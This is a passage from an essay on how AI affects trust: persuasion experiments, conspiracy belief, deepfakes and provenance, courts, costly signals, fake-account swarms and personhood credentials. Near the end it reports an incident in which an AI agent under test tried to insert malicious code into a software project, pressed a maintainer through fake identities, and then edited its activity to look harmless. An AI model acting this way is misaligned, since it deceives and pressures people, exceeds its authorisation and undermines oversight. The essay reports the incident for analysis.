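None of this shows that AI persuades better than a skilled person. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford then tested whether it does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, human persuaders competed with models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on ten UK policy questions, and the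 best of the skilled persuaders could win £1,000.

The models moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, and 5.6 points more than the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They moved it 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had chosen the issues themselves. Most of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but they still moved opinion 4.1 points less than the models did.

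The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the team limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

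Listeners could barely tell how much of what they heard was false. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that vigilance filters out falsehoods during a conversation.

But when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to about zero. The effects on giving were no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers, who spent a median of 14 minutes in each political conversation. A real campaign has to win that attention first, which may largely explain why field experiments on campaigns find so little effect.

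### Arguing people out of false beliefs, and into them

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded with evidence tailored to their beliefs. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could not change such beliefs because they meet emotional needs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand later deposited a correction archive of the study's data, and their description of it repeats the 20% figure.

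The method also works on new theories, before investigators have established much. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried it within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They recruited 472 people who suspected a conspiracy in the first case and 1,042 in the second. Both times, the method lowered belief by about seven points on a 100-point scale, compared with chatting about something else. A list of the known facts lowered belief much less.

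Evidence that the effect carries over to other events is mixed. Participants in the Trump study who had talked with the debunking AI were less likely to suspect a cover-up after a second attempt on his life two months later. In the Kirk study, the conversations had no measurable effect on beliefs about a later shooting at a church in Michigan. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extends the method to these theories. The teams behind these studies share several members, so their results are not independent replications.

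If people are persuaded by evidence, truth might have a natural advantage, since there is more and better evidence for it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for it or against it. With a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could easily be chance. The standard version did about as well in both directions. In the first experiment, people who heard the case for the theory rated the arguments as stronger than people who heard the case against it did, and their trust in AI rose more.

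Mercier may be right that people respond to good arguments, but during a conversation they cannot check whether the evidence in those arguments is real.

Truth had some advantages. Arguments against a theory shifted the beliefs of 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. When a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. They were also much more willing to post against a theory after the AI had debunked it than to post in support of one after the AI had promoted it, although the researchers measured this with mock posts.

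When told to use only accurate arguments, GPT-4o raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, but could still lower it by 11. The share of plainly false claims in its arguments for them fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. This counts against Quattrociocchi and colleagues' suggestion that nothing inside a model separates true statements from false ones, because the model could produce fewer false ones on request. The instruction did not make the model harmless, since a selection of true facts can still mislead.

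Among newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief in them by 16 to 23 points. Whether conversations with AI inform or mislead people therefore depends heavily on the companies that build the models and the people who instruct them, and listeners seem poorly able to protect themselves from being misled.

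### Believing liars and doubting honest people

These experiments mostly measure how much people come to believe a speaker who says false things. People can also stop believing speakers who tell the truth, and protecting them against one of these harms can make the other worse.

In April 1917 British newspapers reported that Germany was boiling down the bodies of its dead soldiers for fat. The story was false, as the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, accepted in Parliament in 1925. In August 1943 Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, doubted accurate reports that Germans were killing people in Poland in gas chambers. He wrote that they reminded him of the corpse story, which he called "a grotesque lie". The British and American governments then removed a reference to gas chambers from a declaration they were about to publish.

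More scepticism would have helped the newspaper readers of 1917, but in 1943 Cavendish-Bentinck was too sceptical and dismissed witnesses who were telling the truth. The false story from 1917 gave him a respectable reason to doubt them. He also believed that Poles and Jews exaggerated German atrocities, so nobody can say how much the old story contributed.

Whether people are harmed more by believing falsehoods or by rejecting truths depends partly on how much of what they hear is false. Suppose a woman hears 1,000 reports, of which 950 are true, and she believes 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false. She accepts 15 falsehoods and rejects 95 truths. If warnings about AI then make her ten percentage points less likely to believe any report, she accepts only 10 falsehoods but rejects 190 truths. The warnings have prevented five false beliefs and 95 true ones. If half the reports were false,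 the same change would prevent 50 false beliefs and 50 true ones.

Alberto Acerbi, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier used simulations in 2022 to argue that raising trust in reliable news would help more than reducing belief in false news, because misinformation was a small part of what most people read. Their argument would be weaker if AI greatly increased the share of misinformation. The subject of the reports also matters, since one false belief about a vaccine can do more damage than disbelieving a hundred true reports about celebrities. In any case, general suspicion is a poor defence if a listener can find some way to tell reliable speakers from unreliable ones, such as their past record or a recording of the event they describe.

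## Recordings as a check on what people say

When George Floyd died in Minneapolis on 25 May 2020, the police department announced that a man had died after a "medical incident". The announcement did not mention that an officer had knelt on his neck for about nine minutes. Darnella Frazier, a 17-year-old bystander, had filmed it on her phone, and the city dismissed four officers the day after Floyd's death. Her video let people see what had happened without relying on her word, which few would have taken over the department's.

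In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), the philosopher Regina Rini argues that recordings support testimony in two ways. First, they correct it afterwards, as Frazier's video did. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, and his aides repeated the denial. Then a tape from his office showed that he had tried to use the CIA to obstruct the FBI's inquiry. He resigned in August 1974, within days of the tape's release.

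Recordings also affect what people say before anyone checks it, and Rini thinks this matters more. People who know that a camera may have caught an event have a reason to describe it accurately, even if no recording ever appears. After Donald Trump dismissed the FBI director James Comey in 2017, he hinted that he had tapes of their conversations, then admitted that he had none. Rini thinks this helped Comey by reminding the public that he had been speaking knowing that tapes might exist.

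Under the earlier inequality, a person does better by being honest if g < pL. Recordings raise p, the chance that others discover a lie. Suppose a minister would gain 10 from a lie and lose 50 if it came out. At a 10% chance of exposure, his expected loss is 5, so he does better by lying. If phones in the room raise the chance to 30%, his expected loss is 15, and he does better by being honest. But if half the public would dismiss any recording as a deepfake, his expected loss falls to 7.5 and he again does better by lying, even if nobody has forged anything.

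This check mostly applies to public events, since few people expect what they say at home to be recorded. Rini suspects that false testimony has declined since recording became widespread, but does not measure this. Any decline would be hard to separate from the effects of other changes over the same 150 years.

A recording can settle a dispute between witnesses only if it is evidence independent of anyone's word. Rini illustrates this with a painting of a Greek temple in Sicily that did not match her memory of the place. A photograph showed that the painter had moved things around for a better composition. The viewer of a painting relies on the painter's honesty and skill, much as a listener relies on a speaker's, whereas a photograph shows what was in front of the lens, including things the photographer never noticed. Rini fears that deepfakes will make recordings like paintings, which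 are only as reliable as whoever made them. Recordings would then be another form of testimony, and people could no longer use them to check what witnesses say.

Rini expects this to happen through what she calls backstop crises, public disputes in which a recording seems to settle a question and someone then plausibly calls it fake. Even if most people eventually reach the right answer, they learn that the next recording may be challenged in the same way. Societies managed without recordings before the nineteenth century, but nobody alive in a rich country has experience of this, and she doubts that the old habits would suit a world of instant global communication.

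### How much information a video carries

Don Fallis's *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) gives a more exact account of the loss. It uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's theory of signals, on which a signal R carries the information that S is true if

P(R | S) > P(R | not S),

that is, if the signal is more likely when S is true than when it is false. The wider the gap, the more information the signal carries. Coral snakes have red, yellow and black stripes that signal venom. Harmless king snakes have similar stripes, and the more of them there are, the less the stripes reveal about whether a snake is dangerous. Deepfakes do the same to video by making it more likely that a video of an event appears when the event never happened.

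Suppose that all genuine videos look real, that a share g of videos are genuine, and that a share q of the fakes also look real. The probability that a real-looking video is genuine is then

g / [g + (1 − g)q].

Assume that every genuine video passes as real. If 99% of videos are genuine and 5% of fakes also pass, the probability that a video that passes is genuine is 0.9995. If 80% are genuine and 95% of fakes pass, the probability falls to about 0.81. A drop this large requires fakes to be both common and convincing. If 95% of fakes pass but fakes remain at 1% of videos, the probability is still about 0.99, and it is also about 0.99 if fakes grow to 20% of videos but only 5% of them pass.

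These averages understate the problem for the videos that matter most, because forgers have little reason to fake unimportant ones. Suppose that 1% of senators take bribes, and that a convincing video emerges for one in ten of those who do. If forgery is so hard that such a video appears for only one in 10,000 honest senators, there is a 91% chance that a senator shown taking a bribe is guilty. If forgers produce one for one in 20 honest senators, the chance falls to 2%. The video is still twice as likely to exist if the senator is guilty, so it is some evidence of guilt, but not enough to justify a conviction.

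Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accept that deepfakes produce more false positives but expect the system to survive. If harmless snakes with warning colours became too common, predators would ignore the colours, which would then no longer protect the snakes. In the same way, people would ignore deepfakes if they became too common, and forgers would gain little by making more. This may limit how many people deepfakes deceive, but recordings would still fail as a check on what people say, because viewers who cannot tell fakes from genuine videos would have to ignore both. *Deepfakes*, Cavedon-Taylor's survey of the philosophical debate, adds that a fake can do harm even if nobody believes it, for example by making people associate a woman with a sexual act she never performed. He compares deepfakes to online trolling, which has become more sophisticated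 as people have got used to it.

Another reply, which Cavedon-Taylor attributes to the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris, is that viewers can judge a video by who presents it. Footage from a careful broadcaster would remain good evidence because the broadcaster had checked it. This would preserve much of what people learn from the news. But if a video is credible only because a broadcaster vouches for it, viewers can't use it to check what that broadcaster says. The reply is also of little help to a witness like Frazier, who had no reputation that would make viewers trust her video. Rini notes that recordings have sometimes let members of marginalised groups confront a public that would not take their word.

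### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a wrongdoer gains by calling genuine evidence fake. They predicted that this advantage would grow as the public learned how convincing fakes could be. If they are right, campaigns that warn people about deepfakes could help liars.

Casting doubt on a recording does not always work. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexual harassment and released an audio recording. Fukuda said he could not tell whether the voice was his, because he only heard his own voice through his body. Few people believed him, and he resigned. A denial is more plausible if listeners know that anyone could have faked the recording with a cheap program.

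In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. They ran five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read a report or watched a video about a real political scandal, then saw a response that the researchers had attributed to the politician. In some versions he falsely called the story misinformation, either to create uncertainty about what was true or to rally his supporters against his opponents. Both tactics raised support for him when the evidence was a written report, and they worked better than apologising or saying nothing. They had little effect when the evidence was a video. The false denials did not reduce participants' general trust in the media.

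The difference between text and video is good evidence that the backstop still worked when the team ran the experiments. It is weaker evidence about the present, because realistic text-to-video programs have reached the public since then. The experiments also tested one denial at a time, while Rini's prediction is about the effect of a long series of disputes. Repeating the video experiment every year would show whether the backstop is weakening.

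Other experiments suggest how recordings might become a weaker check. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 people in the UK different versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. The deceptive versions left more viewers uncertain than deceived, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. In 2022 John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that general warnings about deepfakes did not help people spot manipulated political videos, but made them more likely to call real ones fake. Müller and Choong's results for genuine speech fit the same pattern, although they may instead be explained by fakes that were harder to detect. None of these studies tested whether a guilty politician benefits from the extra doubt.

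Doubt about recordings can also spread when nobody is lying. In late 2018 President Ali Bongo of Gabon, who had not appeared in public since a stroke, gave a video address. Some opponents believed that he was dead and that the video was a deepfake. Rini thinks the video was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to an attempted coup.

Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, takes the argument further, suggesting that as synthetic media becomes common and hard to distinguish from real recordings, societies may rationally discount digital evidence altogether. People would then err by rejecting genuine recordings rather than by believing fakes, and everyone would need extra time and money to establish what happened, a burden Ferrara calls an epistemic tax. Some organisations already bear it. In early 2024 a company employee in Hong Kong transferred large sums after a group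 video call with faked versions of senior colleagues. To prevent this, a firm has to confirm every large transfer through a separate channel, including the legitimate ones.

Ferrara is making a forecast, and he names trends that would support it, such as more false denials of genuine evidence and longer delays before people agree on what is authentic. "Altogether" seems too strong on Fallis's account, because it would be rational to ignore a video completely only if it were equally likely to exist whether or not the event happened. Several independent recordings can also make a strong case together, even if each is weak. In 2016 Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter's arm, but journalists found two videos from different angles that showed him doing it. Rini worries that a forger could now produce the second angle as easily as the first. Corroboration would then depend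 on showing that the recordings came from different people, which is harder than comparing the pictures.

### Faked photographs and the norms against them

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks predictions like these rest on a mistaken view of how recordings give people knowledge. He argues that viewers have always depended on other people, though seldom on one particular person. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, and someone who believes a news photograph relies on a profession that punishes manipulation. Film needed such standards too, because until the 1980s manufacturers calibrated it for white skin, so it misrepresented darker faces even in unaltered pictures. On this view, deepfakes are another way to violate norms that people already broke by cropping, mislabelling and slowing down footage,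 and they make recordings less reliable without changing what kind of evidence recordings provide.

Habgood-Coote is probably right that recordings always depended on other people. But a large enough difference in degree can still remove the check on what people say, as the senator's case shows, whether or not recordings become a different kind of evidence. He gives a better reply in a footnote, which suggests that different sources of testimony could check one another even if video became just one more source. Courts and historians compared testimony this way long before there were cameras. This depends on the witnesses being independent, and it is slower than playing a tape.

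His second objection is that photographers have manipulated their pictures since the 1840s, often to deceive. In the 1860s William Mumler sold portraits that showed his customers beside ghosts, which he made by double exposure. After his trial in 1869 the New York World asked who could trust a photograph again. In 1871 Eugène Appert faked photographs of killings by the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government. He photographed the streets and the posed actors separately, pasted the communards' heads onto the actors' bodies, and sold the results with dates and lists of names. Cameramen filmed toy boats and presented the footage as naval battles of the Spanish-American War of 1898, and in the 1920s the New York Evening Graphic printed composite pictures of scandals that nobody had photographed.

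Fakes became less common in newspapers because journalists' attitudes to faking changed. In the 1880s reporters openly added invented details to make stories livelier, and "fake" was a neutral word for this. By the late 1890s it had become an insult among reporters, and news photographers later built their reputation by using it against colleagues who altered pictures. People could still learn from photographs despite the fakes, so Habgood-Coote argues that anyone who thinks deepfakes make recordings worthless should say the same about photographs for most of their history.

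This history is strong evidence that deepfakes are not unprecedented. It is less reassuring about how quickly norms can recover, since news photography took decades to reform. Editors could also dismiss photographers who cheated, but an anonymous account has no editor. And as Rini points out, for much of that period people could check a doubtful photograph against video. In 2019, for example, a journalist looked for video to check a picture that seemed to show Joe Biden biting his wife's finger at a rally. People who doubt a video have no obvious medium to check it against.

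Habgood-Coote's last objection is that writers on deepfakes treat a social problem as a technical one, and so put too much hope in detection software and neglect the reasons people distrust the press. He would rather make "deepfake" a term of condemnation, as "fake" became, remove the profits from deepfake pornography, ban forums that share it and take down free deepfake tools. He cites a 2014 campaign in which Black women on Twitter used a hashtag to expose people who were pretending to be Black.

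Some of his argument is out of date. He wrote when most deepfakes looked clumsy and took skill to make, which he saw as a reason for calm. Viewers' poor scores on clips from 2025 suggest that this reason no longer holds. Taking down a tool also does little once people have copied it. But his main point still stands, because technical remedies only work if people adopt them and act on the results.

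### Records of where a recording came from

Detection software looks for signs of forgery in a finished file, and a forger can keep adjusting a fake until the software misses it. Provenance records avoid this contest by documenting a genuine recording from the moment of capture. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft and other companies founded in 2021. For a photograph it works roughly as follows:

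1. The camera computes a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the picture.
2. It signs the hash, along with details such as the time, using a secret key stored in the camera. A certificate links the key to the manufacturer.
3. If someone edits the picture, the editing program records the changes and signs the new version.
4. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signatures. If they match, nobody has altered the file since the last signature.

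Cameras that sign their footage could partly restore recordings as a check on what people say. An official caught on signed footage would have to claim that someone had broken the camera's security, which is harder to believe than a general complaint about deepfakes. However, the signature doesn't show whether the scene was staged. A camera pointed at a high-quality screen can also produce a correctly signed photograph of a fake, unless it also records something that reveals the screen, such as depth.

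The keys and cameras can fail too. In 2025 a photographer found that he could use the multiple-exposure mode of Nikon's Z6III to get a valid signature for a picture the camera had not taken. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked the certificates. Ferrara lists more ordinary failures: websites may strip the record when someone uploads a file, viewers may have no convenient way to read it, and many recordings come from devices that don't make one.

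Unsigned recordings are the hardest problem. A missing signature is weak evidence of forgery while most genuine videos lack one, but it becomes stronger evidence as signing spreads. Suppose 80% of real-looking videos are genuine, and 90% of the genuine ones carry a valid signature but no fakes do. Then 72 in every 100 videos are signed, and only 8 of the other 28 are genuine. An unsigned video therefore has a 29% chance of being genuine, down from 80% before signing began. Viewers are right to be more suspicious, but a bystander whose old phone cannot sign videos loses credibility through no fault of her own, and a liar can demand a signature he knows she cannot supply. Ferrara recommends starting with recordings whose authenticity matters most, such as official announcements and evidence for trials. That would help institutions prove what they said more than it would help the public catch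 them lying.

### Recordings in court

Early American courts usually admitted a photograph as an illustration of what a witness had seen, and the witness vouched for it. Courts later began to accept recordings of events that no witness had seen, such as film from a bank's automatic camera, if there was evidence that the equipment worked reliably. Rini describes this as a shift from treating photographs as part of someone's testimony to treating them as evidence in their own right.

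Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers a recording must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they claim. For example, the person who filmed it can testify, or an engineer can explain how the system stored it. This is a low bar, because the jury makes the final decision. For a voice recording, it can be enough for someone who knows the speaker to identify the voice. This makes the rule vulnerable to voice cloning, since listeners usually mistake a clone for the person it imitates.

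Litigants can exploit uncertainty about recordings to disown real ones or submit fakes. In 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers declined to confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk were authentic, arguing that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge called the argument deeply troubling because it would let famous people disown anything they had said on camera. In 2025, another California judge dismissed a case after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake of a witness.

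That year the committee that drafts the federal rules considered a stricter test for suspected deepfakes but held it in reserve. The party objecting to a recording would first have to offer real evidence of fabrication. Only then would the other side have to show that the recording was more likely than not to be authentic. If a bare accusation were enough to trigger the higher standard, any party could claim the liar's dividend by calling a genuine recording fake. But if a fake is good enough, the objecting party may have no evidence to offer.

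In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) assume that fakes will cost nothing to make and be technically indistinguishable from genuine recordings, but they still expect courts to cope. Trials have relied on oral testimony for centuries, even though anyone can invent it, because lawyers question where it came from, who gains from it and whether it fits the other evidence. Diamantis et al. expect jurors to judge recordings the same way, and believe that people will understand reality better once they stop automatically trusting digital media.

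This is a convincing account of how a well-run trial could work without reliable video. Courts would still get some cases wrong that a tape would have settled, and contesting a recording may require an expert whom one side can't afford. Diamantis and colleagues also argue that whatever solves the problem in court could solve it elsewhere, which seems doubtful. A jury hears both sides and has to stay until the end, and witnesses risk prosecution for perjury. Someone who sees a video on her phone the night before an election usually doesn't know who made it, and she judges it in a few seconds without hearing anyone cross-examined.

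## Signals that are believed because they are costly

An employer with sixty applications for one job can check very little of what the applicants say about themselves, but she can see how much effort each of them made. A letter that discusses the details of her project took longer to write than one sent to every employer. Such a letter is a costly signal, a sign that people believe because it is expensive or difficult to produce without the quality it indicates. Generative AI makes many of these signals easy to produce.

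### When a cost carries information

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) set out the idea, using education as the signal. Suppose half the applicants for a job are able and half are less able. An able worker is worth 10 to an employer and a less able one is worth 6, and competition makes employers pay workers what they seem to be worth. Being taken for able therefore raises an applicant's pay from 6 to 10. Sending the signal costs an able applicant 2 and a less able one 6, perhaps because the less able need much longer to understand the job. An able applicant gains 2 by sending it and a less able one would lose 2, so only the able send it, and an employer who trusts the signal is always right.

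If AI cuts both costs to 0.5, every applicant gains 3.5 by sending a letter, as long as employers trust it. So everyone sends one, employers can no longer use letters to tell applicants apart, and they pay every applicant the average of 8. Applicants may still have to send letters, because an employer could take a missing one as a bad sign.

The signal works only if the reward lies between its cost to able applicants and its cost to the others. If sending it cost everyone 5, nobody would send it. If AI cut the cost to 0.5 for able applicants but only to 5 for the others, the signal would work as well as before and waste less effort. So easier writing is a problem only if it becomes easy for the people the signal used to keep out.

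Even then, the loss in this example is small. Able workers' earnings after paying for the signal fall from 8 to 7.5, while less able workers' earnings rise from 6 to 7.5. Able workers have reason to complain, but the same people do the same work and spend less on signalling overall.

The damage is greater if good workers or sellers can leave. George Akerlof showed why in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), with the example of second-hand cars. Suppose there are equal numbers of good, middling and bad cars, which buyers value at £10,000, £8,000 and £6,000. Their owners won't accept less than £9,000, £7,500 and £5,000. If buyers could tell the cars apart, every car would sell. Since they can't, they offer the average value, £8,000, and the owners of good cars refuse. The remaining cars are worth £7,000 on average, so buyers lower their offer, and the owners of middling cars refuse too. Only the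 bad cars sell, although the sale of any of the cars would have benefited both buyer and owner. Economists call this adverse selection.

The market shrinks this way only if the owners of good cars refuse to sell for £5,000. If every owner would accept that price, all the cars would still sell. Akerlof also described how buyers and sellers protect themselves, for example with guarantees and brand names.

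### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for these effects on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short remote jobs. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to grade over half of the applications on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job description. Letters copied almost word for word from the applicant's own earlier ones got no credit for tailoring. The site also recorded how long applicants took between opening a job description and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A signal can therefore be informative even when it takes little effort to send.

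In that period the letters worked much as Spence's model predicts. The same person usually wrote a more tailored application when she spent longer on it, and people who sent more tailored letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Raising an application's score by one standard deviation improved the applicant's chances as much as lowering her price by $26, for jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers seem to have valued evidence that the applicant had thought about their job. Good grammar, a professional tone and claims of relevant experience made no clear difference.

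In April 2023 the site introduced a button that writes the application. Letters written with the button scored more than twice as high as the average letter before ChatGPT, and those that took longer scored lower. By the spring of 2024, the same relative improvement in score was worth only $15, and the score no longer predicted how well the job would go. The average job attracted 63 applications, up from 29.

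To estimate how this affects who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if letters carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Abler workers tended to need higher pay to accept a job, so they lost out when employers had to choose mainly on price. This is a mild form of Akerlof's problem. The total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because employers paid less for the weaker workers and nobody spent time on letters.

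The 19% and 14% figures come from simulating an extreme case, since real employers still gave the letters some weight. The model also infers ability from how much workers charged and how long they spent on applications, because nobody measured it directly. On the real site, the job completion rate stayed at 99% of its earlier level. That would be surprising if employers were hiring many more incompetent people, unless AI had also made those people better at coding.

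### What employers use instead

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million applications from 2023 on the same website, before and after the button was launched. They measured tailoring by how closely a letter's wording matched the job description. After the launch, the link between tailoring and the chance that an employer would contact the applicant weakened by 52%. It weakened by 36% even for letters written without the button. Some of those applicants may have used ChatGPT, but people who still wrote their own letters lost credibility too.

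Employers put more weight on applicants' records instead. The link between an applicant's reputation score on the site and her chance of hearing from the employer grew by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in pay, the share of jobs filled or the share completed. This suggests that the market coped, and it supports the objection that people will find new signals when old ones fail. It doesn't contradict the simulation's main result, because who gets hired can change even when the number of hires doesn't.

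Newcomers may have suffered much of the harm, since they have no record to show. Reputation may also be a poor substitute for the letters. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything else employers could see about a worker, including her reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Cui and colleagues followed the market for only five months after the launch. They also note that first-time job seekers and college applicants may have few other signals to offer.

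AI also makes checking easier. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to grade about 1.6 million letters, and its grades differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' grades differed from each other. An employer could use a similar program to read all 63 applications, but this would be of little use if the letters no longer show who is able. Easier checking helps only when it tests something that is still hard to fake. For example, a program can run each applicant's sample code and report whether it works. That is enough for an employer who only wants working code, whether or not AI helped to write it, but an employer who wants to know what the applicant can do alone has to watch her work.

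For this reason, meeting people in person may become more valuable. An interviewer who gives an applicant a problem on a whiteboard can be fairly sure who is solving it. However, few people on Freelancer.com could meet in person. The largest group of applicants lives in India and the largest group of employers in the United States, and the site exists to let them work together without meeting.

### A meeting with nobody in it

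A video call used to be a good substitute for meeting in person because it was so hard to fake. In the Hong Kong fraud mentioned earlier, an employee of the engineering company Arup received a message in January 2024, apparently from the chief financial officer, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected a scam at first, but then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues. After the call, the employee sent the fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$25 million) in 15 transfers. According to Ferrara, the fraudsters had made the fake meeting from publicly available video and voice recordings.

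Spence's reasoning applies here too. Real colleagues can join a call at almost no cost. An impostor once needed a roomful of convincing lookalikes, which would have been close to impossible to assemble even for $25 million. AI brought the cost of faking the call far below the reward, but the employee still took the call as proof that the colleagues were real. Ferrara argues that many organisations are exposed in this way because they designed their procedures when certain kinds of proof were expensive to forge.

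A call to the finance chief's usual number would have been harder to fake, because the fraudsters would have needed to control his phone as well as imitate his face. One large case doesn't show how common such frauds are, and victims often keep quiet about them.

### How many people seem to agree

People also treat the number of people who say something as a signal. If forty residents write to a councillor about a dangerous junction, she has reason to take their concern seriously, because each of them gave up part of an evening to write. Agreement can also be good evidence of what is true. Suppose ten people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question on which the councillor has no opinion. If they judge independently and all give the same answer, it has a 98% chance of being right. If one person gives all ten answers from different accounts, the chance is only 60%.

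In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that AI could be used to fake widespread agreement. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories that pursue a shared goal on several platforms with little human oversight. The accounts vary what they say and adapt to people's replies. A single operator could run thousands of them and place the same idea in many communities at once, so that people who disagree about everything else seem to agree about it. Since people often adjust their opinions to what others around them seem to think, the false agreement could then become partly real.

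Older networks of fake accounts had limited reach and were easier to catch because they posted similar messages at similar times. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which paid people to run fake accounts, ran a campaign on Twitter around the 2016 US election. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study that found 1% of users saw 70% of the material, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI could overcome the limits of such operations, since software can work around the clock and test thousands of variations. That is plausible, but the Russian campaign may have failed for reasons other than the cost of labour. AI-run accounts would still have to get the attention of people who don't already agree with them.

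Schroeder and colleagues describe these harms as conditional and expect people to adapt, for example by moving to smaller groups or relying more on professional journalism. But adapting has drawbacks here too. If users start to doubt that unknown accounts belong to real people, they may pay more attention to celebrities and accounts with many followers, and ordinary people would find it harder to get a hearing, like newcomers on Freelancer.com. Someone could also discredit a real critic by calling her a bot.

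An AI agent has already used fake identities to try to pressure someone. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could solve cyber-security problems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

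Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had given it open access to the internet, switched off the developer's filters against cyber misuse and, in some runs, accidentally made the task look impossible to complete without breaking the rules. Agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. It is unclear how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The incident therefore shows that a model can come up with this tactic by itself, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

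The maintainer's refusal is some evidence that people can resist this kind of pressure, but others have given in to it. In 2022 several accounts, which investigators now suspect were fake, complained to the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils, a small program included in many versions of Linux, that he was too slow and should share control. He agreed to share it, and in 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered that his new partner had added a hidden way into other people's computers. The operation took more than two years of work. AI could let someone attempt the same thing on hundreds of projects at once. AISI warns that in several cases during its test, only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

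### Proof that an account belongs to a person

If fake people are a problem because they cost so little, one remedy is to make them expensive again. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential that shows a website that its holder is a person without revealing which person. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A woman proves to an issuer, such as a government office, that she is a real person and has not had a credential from it before. She might do this by appearing in person or showing a physical document.
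2. The issuer gives her one credential, which she keeps on her phone.
3. When she joins a website, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of cryptography that shows she has a valid credential without showing which one.
4. The website knows her by a pseudonym that works only there. If it bans her, she can't use the same credential to open another account.
5. Other websites see different pseudonyms. Nobody can use the credential to link them to one another or to her, even if the websites and the issuer share their records.

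Adler and colleagues think AI cannot pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography, and the scheme relies on both. Someone who wanted a thousand fake accounts on a site that allowed one per credential would have to buy, borrow or steal about a thousand credentials. A ban would also matter more, because a troublemaker could no longer easily replace a name that had a bad reputation. In 2001, Friedman and Resnick had suggested irreplaceable pseudonyms for much the same reason.

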